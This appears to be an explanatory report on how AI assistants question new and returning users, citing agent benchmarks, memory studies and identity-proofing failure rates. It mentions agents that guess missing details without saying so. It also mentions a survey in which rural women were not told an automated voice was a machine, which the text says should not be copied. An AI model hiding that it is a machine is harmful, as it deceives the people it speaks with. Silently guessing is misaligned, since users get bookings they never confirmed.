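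Whether speaking is easier than typing depends on the person. Maurya compared several ways of asking the questions in the survey of rural Indian women. On average, women answered 46% of the questions when a volunteer read a paper form aloud, 51% when they used a form on their phones, and 74% when an automated voice asked the questions by telephone. The figure rose to 83% when the voice spoke more slowly and respectfully, reassured women who hesitated, and reminded them that they could skip any question. It rose to 89% when the voice also used local forms of address and small sounds of acknowledgement, though this last increase could be due to chance.

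These comparisons are suggestive at best, because Maurya did not assign the formats at random and each volunteer used only one. Nobody checked whether the additional answers were accurate. The women also did not know that they were talking to a machine, and a company should not copy that part of the study.

By contrast, people in online survey panels, who are used to typing, had trouble giving their answers more often when they spoke to an AI interviewer than when they typed, according to *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026). Some found that the interviewer replied too quickly or too slowly. An assistant that knows little about a user therefore shouldn't assume that either format is easier, and should offer both.

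The loss of care in checking needs a different remedy, because an easier question does not prevent it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the assistant can identify the subjects it has asked about, so it can check those parts of its reply more thoroughly before sending it. In the smart lock case, it would compare the bracket's delivery date with the one-week deadline.

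## When familiar users are served at once and others are questioned first

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant to book a table for the next evening. Ana's assistant has a record of where she likes to eat, so it books a table there. Ben's first asks him what he eats, how far he will travel and how much he can spend. The concern is that services will settle into this pattern, serving regular customers at once and questioning everyone else first. How bad that would be depends largely on whether Ben has to answer these questions once or every time.

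No published study seems to compare how many questions the same assistant asks real newcomers and real regulars. OpenAI's Model Spec lets the assistant skip a question when its memory already holds the answer, so regulars may get fewer questions. The best evidence on what assistants do comes from tests with simulated users.

### What changes as the record grows

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on a simulated iPhone. The phone's fictional owner, Jordan Avery, had 26 apps and a record of 3,051 past activities, such as payments, messages and workouts. The agents received 130 requests that left something out. They could work out some of the missing details from the record, but had to ask Jordan, played by a language model, for the rest. For example, if Jordan asks to book the usual restaurant for tomorrow, past bookings show which restaurant that is, but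 not how many people are coming this time.

The agents rarely asked for missing details. Claude Opus 5, which did best, asked for 44.2% of the details that only Jordan could supply, and the other six asked for between 10.6% and 25.7%. When Jordan wanted a round trip and gave no dates, one agent booked the dates that the app had filled in. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the necessary operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. In this test, the agents were more likely to guess what a user with a long record wanted, without saying so, than to ask.

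Ning and colleagues then varied how much of the record the agents saw, from none to all. Agents that saw more asked fewer questions, and fewer of those were needless, because the agents stopped asking for information already in the record. For Qwen3.8-27B, seeing the 50 most relevant activities raised accuracy on details that could be determined from the record from 35% to 63%, and seeing the full record did not raise it further. But a longer record did not help agents notice which details they still had to ask about. The share of these details that Qwen3.8-27B asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

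This resembles the pattern that people fear, since the same agent questions a stranger more than an acquaintance. However, the study varied one persona's history rather than comparing people, so it can't show how agents treat users whose tastes or ways of writing differ from Jordan's. The study also suggests that familiarity has a drawback, because the agent with the full record skipped some necessary questions as well as some needless ones.

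The researchers picked the 50 activities for each task out of 3,051. Ben might build up 50 activities in a few weeks, but his first 50 might not include any restaurants.

The tasks suggest that a user's history could remove about two thirds of the questions, at least for requests that researchers deliberately made vague. The average task involved 1.98 choices that the record could settle and 0.89 that only Jordan could. A perfect assistant would have to ask for 0.89 details per task with the whole record and up to 2.87 with none. The remaining third of the questions concerns the occasion, such as the number of guests, and Ana has to answer those as often as Ben does.

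A developer can reduce silent guessing by instructing the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before it starts. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 asked 1.37 questions per task, up from 0.24. It sought 85.0% of the details it had to ask for, up from 25.7%, and completed 53.8% of tasks, up from 39.2%. But only 42.5% of its requests for information were necessary, down from 60.4%. These agents had Jordan's full record, so the instruction may lead agents to put even well-known users through something like an interview.

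### Assistants that ask again

The assistant will ask Ben fewer questions over time only if it keeps his answers and uses them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested this with four simulated users based on television characters. Each had 99 sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. The users had preferences about how the assistant should help, such as whether it should check with them before acting and how it should ask for missing information. They showed these preferences through their reactions and never stated them as settings. The researchers then gave the assistant new tasks and recorded whether it chose the user's preferred approach.

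Without any memory, the assistant chose correctly 49.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 45.2% expected from random choices. Three memory systems that search past sessions for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. A fourth system, which keeps running notes in a file and gives the model the whole file, reached 59.2%. When the researchers told the assistant what the user preferred, it chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so the models could follow preferences that the memory systems mostly failed to supply.

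The search-based systems often had the information. In one case, all four systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder. The three search-based systems returned other events from the user's past but not the objection, and the assistant was just as forward again. In a sample of test sessions, the search-based systems gave the model a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes.

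Even the assistant with notes handled changing preferences badly. When a preference changed during the four months, it chose correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases. It also applied habits from work to private life, and the reverse. The assistants had the most trouble with how users wanted them to request information and handle several topics, where accuracy stayed between 34% and 44% with every memory system. The study used only four invented users, but the results make it hard to assume that a few months of use will end unwanted questions.

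### Proving who you are

Governments have long made some people do more than others to get the same service. When somebody applies for benefits online, the agency may verify their identity, a process officials call remote identity proofing. The agency compares what the applicant provides with existing records, so the check goes most smoothly for people with many records.

CBPP's *Remote Identity Proofing* describes a common method of checking identity, in which applicants answer multiple-choice questions about their past, such as an old address, a car they bought or a former employer. CBPP is a US think tank that opposes compulsory checks for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The questions are usually based on the applicant's credit history. A thief who has only stolen a wallet should not know the answers, but someone with little or no credit history may be unable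 to complete the check. Young people, immigrants and victims of identity theft are among those most likely to have trouble.

An applicant who fails the identity check may have to phone the company that runs it, often a credit bureau, and go through more steps, many of them repetitive. If that fails too, the applicant can't use the online system until they have proved their identity in person. CBPP quotes an advocate in Kentucky who points out that going in person takes time and transport, and that the applicant may then be told to go somewhere else.

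Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, relies on documents instead. According to *Identity Verification* (2024), a report by the federal audit office GAO, applicants first photograph both sides of a state identity card. The data company LexisNexis checks that the card is genuine and that its details belong to a single person, and another service compares them with the state's own records. LexisNexis then checks that the applicant's phone number is theirs and that the phone company bills them for it, and Login.gov sends a code to that phone. An honest applicant could fail because a relative pays for their phone or because they have no suitable card. According to surveys cited by Ehrich, Harris and colleagues (2024) in *Innovations for Identity Proofing and Transaction Monitoring*, about five million adult US citizens had neither a current driving licence nor a state identity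 card, and another 30 million had one with an old name or address.

Many people have thin records. *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), by AFSA, a trade association for lenders, reports that 7.0 million American adults (2.7%) had no credit record in December 2020, and another 25.4 million (9.8%) had one too short or too old to produce a score. In Britain, *GOV.UK One Login* (2024), by GDS, the government's digital service, reports a survey of 2,000 people. Only 22% of those aged 18 to 24 had the active bank accounts, cards or loans that make up a financial footprint, compared with 43% of the general population.

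### How many people fail

The available failure rates measure different things, but several are high. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) examined an earlier British system. In February 2019, 48% of the people who tried to sign up succeeded in a single attempt, compared with the government's forecast of 90%. Among people who tried to use it to claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes, the figure was 38%. The private companies that ran the checks could consult credit histories but not the government's tax and benefit records, which were the most likely to cover those claimants.

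The US Small Business Administration told GAO that 30% to 40% of its users failed when creating a Login.gov account. This figure covers account setup, where the choice of security methods confused some people, so it doesn't show how many would fail the identity check itself. ID.me, a company that checks identities for the US tax agency, says in Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight* that its system had raised pass rates from 40% to over 70% by 2022. The company has an interest in reporting an improvement, but if its figures are right, many earlier failures came from the design of the check rather than from the applicants.

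Some of these rates leave out people who give up. Verify's 48% did not count everyone who dropped out before finishing. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reported that the US Labor Department could not track how many people started but never finished an identity check for unemployment benefits.

Some of the people who fail identity checks are fraudsters, whom the checks are meant to stop. The banks that Ehrich and colleagues interviewed rejected more than 30% of new online applications, and in some cases as many as 90%, partly because of a rise in fake identities. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* analysed 35 million card transactions as American states introduced identity checks in 2020 and 2021. The checks cut payments to suspicious cards by 27% and had little effect on payments to other cards. This is good evidence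 that the checks deter thieves without disrupting most honest claimants, although claimants who never passed the checks may have had no card and so be missing from the data.

An identity check protects taxpayers and the real owner of a name, so it has right answers, and the agency can't let the applicant skip it. But an assistant asks Ben what he wants so that it can serve him better. It can guess if he doesn't reply, and nothing he says can disqualify him. Verify's 38% is therefore a poor guide to how many newcomers would get through an assistant's interview.

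Identity checks better show what happens afterwards, because someone who passes once may not have to repeat them. Britain's current system was under maintenance for four hours on the evening of May 10, 2026. According to a service notice, *identity maintenance* (2026), people who had already proved their identity could reuse their saved details, while new users could not prove theirs on the website and had to use the app or wait.

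The extra wait can be much longer. In July 2025, the US Social Security Administration planned to require a code from an online account before it would handle certain requests by phone, such as a change of address. Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that 3.4 million people would go to a local office instead. An appointment there took 35 days to get, according to CNN's *Social Security is making it harder for seniors to do routine tasks*, while account holders could have settled the matter in one call. The agency later made the code optional, according to AARP's *SSA Drops Proposed Restrictions on Some Phone Services*.

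### When Ben catches up with Ana

Ben's prospects depend on whether his first answer spares him later questions. Suppose that he always wants the same kind of reply, that his answers are reliable, and that answering takes 0.1 off what he gets. If the system stores his answer, he ends up with 0.90 on the first task and 1.00 on every later one. After $n$ tasks, his average is

$$1 - \frac{0.1}{n}$$

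If the system has to ask him every time, his average stays at 0.90. Ana, who gets no questions, has an expected 0.95 on each task.

| Tasks so far | Ben's average if the system stores his answer | Ben's average if it asks every time | Ana's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

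Ben catches up with Ana on the second task and overtakes her on the third. He is then better served because he has told the system what he wants, while it still has to infer what Ana wants. If the system took into account that it could reuse an answer for later requests, it would also question Ana whenever it predicted that she would make at least three similar requests.

In practice, Ben's old answers will cover only some of his tasks. If they cover a share $r$ of them, and the system recognises which ones, his long-run average is $0.90 + 0.10r$. This equals Ana's average when his old answers cover half of his tasks, and exceeds it when they cover more.

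### What keeps people unknown

Several things can keep Ben at 0.90 or below. If he has turned memory off, $r$ is zero. If he keeps bringing new kinds of task, such as a letter to a landlord one week and a tax form the next, his old answers seldom apply. Ana would have the same problem with an unfamiliar task, but her longer history is more likely to contain something relevant.

His wants may also change. If a stored answer is still right only 80% of the time, reusing it gives him an expected 0.80, while asking again gives him 0.90. Reusing the answer is better only if it is right more than 90% of the time. Ning and colleagues give an example of an agent that missed such a change. Jordan had switched from morning runs to morning bike rides, but when Jordan asked to start the usual workout, the agent began recording a run.

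Giving up is worse because it can keep happening. Someone who leaves when the questions appear gets no reply and gives the system no new information, so it asks again on the next visit. The deaf and hard-of-hearing learners who answered none of a chatbot's questions would be in this position if they came back.

If 20 of 100 newcomers leave at the first question, how many stay unknown depends on why they leave. If they leave by chance, for example because the phone rings, and the chance is the same at each visit, fewer than one of the 100 on average would still be unknown after three visits. But if the same 20 find the questions too hard or intrusive every time, all 20 will remain unknown however often they return. No study appears to have measured which case is closer to the truth for AI assistants. The problems with identity checks suggest that the second is at least partly right, since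 someone without a credit history will still lack one on the next attempt.

People who leave without answering can also skew the system's estimate of what newcomers want. Suppose that 60 of the 100 want S, but only four of the 20 who leave do. Of the 80 who answer, 56 want S, so the system estimates that 70% of newcomers want it. If the company then stops asking newcomers and sends them all S, 80% of the group that would have left will get something they don't want.

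### Replying before asking

An assistant can give people something usable before asking a question, so that those who leave without answering still have something. If it questions the 100 newcomers first, the 80 who answer get 0.90 each and the 20 who leave get nothing, for an average of 0.72. If it sends S first and asks underneath whether they wanted the annotated version, the same 20 get an expected 0.60 each, using the 60% that applies to Ben. If the other 80 still answer, the average rises to 0.84.

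Some of the 80 may stop reading once they have a reply, even if it's the wrong one. If a share $x$ of the 100 newcomers answer, the average is $0.60 + 0.30x$, so replying first is better if more than 40 of them answer. This is plausible for a summary that takes a minute to read, but not for anything the assistant can't take back or easily redo.

Offering a different route from the beginning can also reduce the number of people who leave. Login.gov used to send people to a post office only if they failed to upload their identity card. In a trial in early 2024, it also offered the post office at the start, and 57% of the people who proved their identity there had chosen it at that point. An assistant could likewise let newcomers choose between answering a few questions and getting a standard reply they can change.

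### Spreading questions over visits

With a long first interview, people must put in the most effort before they know whether the service is any good. The assistant could instead ask one question per visit. This is similar to capping the number of questions, except that it postpones the remaining questions instead of dropping them.

Suppose a newcomer has four lasting preferences, knowing each one improves every task by 0.05, and each question takes away 0.1. If the assistant asks all four questions on the first visit, a person who never returns loses 0.20, and a person who makes ten visits gains 1.60. If it asks one question on each of the first four visits, the one-time visitor loses only 0.05, but the regular gains only 1.30 because the assistant learns some preferences later. With these figures, spreading the questions is better on average only if more than two thirds of newcomers never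 come back. The case for spreading them is stronger if a long interview drives away people who would otherwise have become regulars.

This works only for preferences that last. The assistant can't put off asking how many people are coming to dinner until Ben's next visit.

### Answers that travel with the user

Someone who changes assistants normally starts again as a new user. If Ben could take his answers with him, the new service would not have to ask for them. Governments already do something similar with proof of identity. According to GDS (2026), GOV.UK One Login gives more than 16.6 million people one account for over 220 government services.

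Since February 2026, GDS has also let people who can't use the identity app answer security questions based on the benefits department's records, such as whether they receive a particular disability payment. These questions can help people whom credit-based questions miss, and Verify's companies couldn't use records of this kind. GDS says early results are promising and more people are completing the check online, but it has not yet given a figure.

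Portable answers have risks for users. A mistake would follow Ben from one service to the next. So would a preference that suits only one setting, and the assistants that Li and colleagues tested already confused work with private life within a single service. Shared systems can also spread requirements. CBPP warns that if one programme behind a shared sign-in requires identity proofing, all the programmes behind it may end up requiring it. If everyone were expected to give assistants a full profile, people who prefer to leave no record would be worse off than they are now. Ben should therefore be able to see what his profile contains, send only part of it, or use a service without one.

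### Publishing who waits

A company may not notice that newcomers wait longer unless it measures their wait separately. The British government does something similar for digital identity by monitoring how inclusive certified services are and publishing the findings every year, according to Enabling Digital Identity's *Publishing the second year of inclusion data* (2025). For an assistant, a useful measure would be the time from request to first usable reply, broken down by how much history the system has on the user and, where users agree, by language or disability.

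Average wait times have to include people who give up before they get a usable reply. Suppose eight out of ten newcomers get one in a minute, while the other two would need ten minutes of questions and leave before the end. If the company counts only those who finish, it will report an average wait of one minute, although the average time needed by all ten was 2.8 minutes. The company could even shorten its reported wait by making its questions more tiresome, because more of the people who need the longest would leave and not be counted.

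The company could also easily improve waiting time in the wrong way, by never asking Ben anything. That would eliminate his wait but leave him at 0.60. The company should therefore publish both how often each group's first reply was right and how long the group waited for it.
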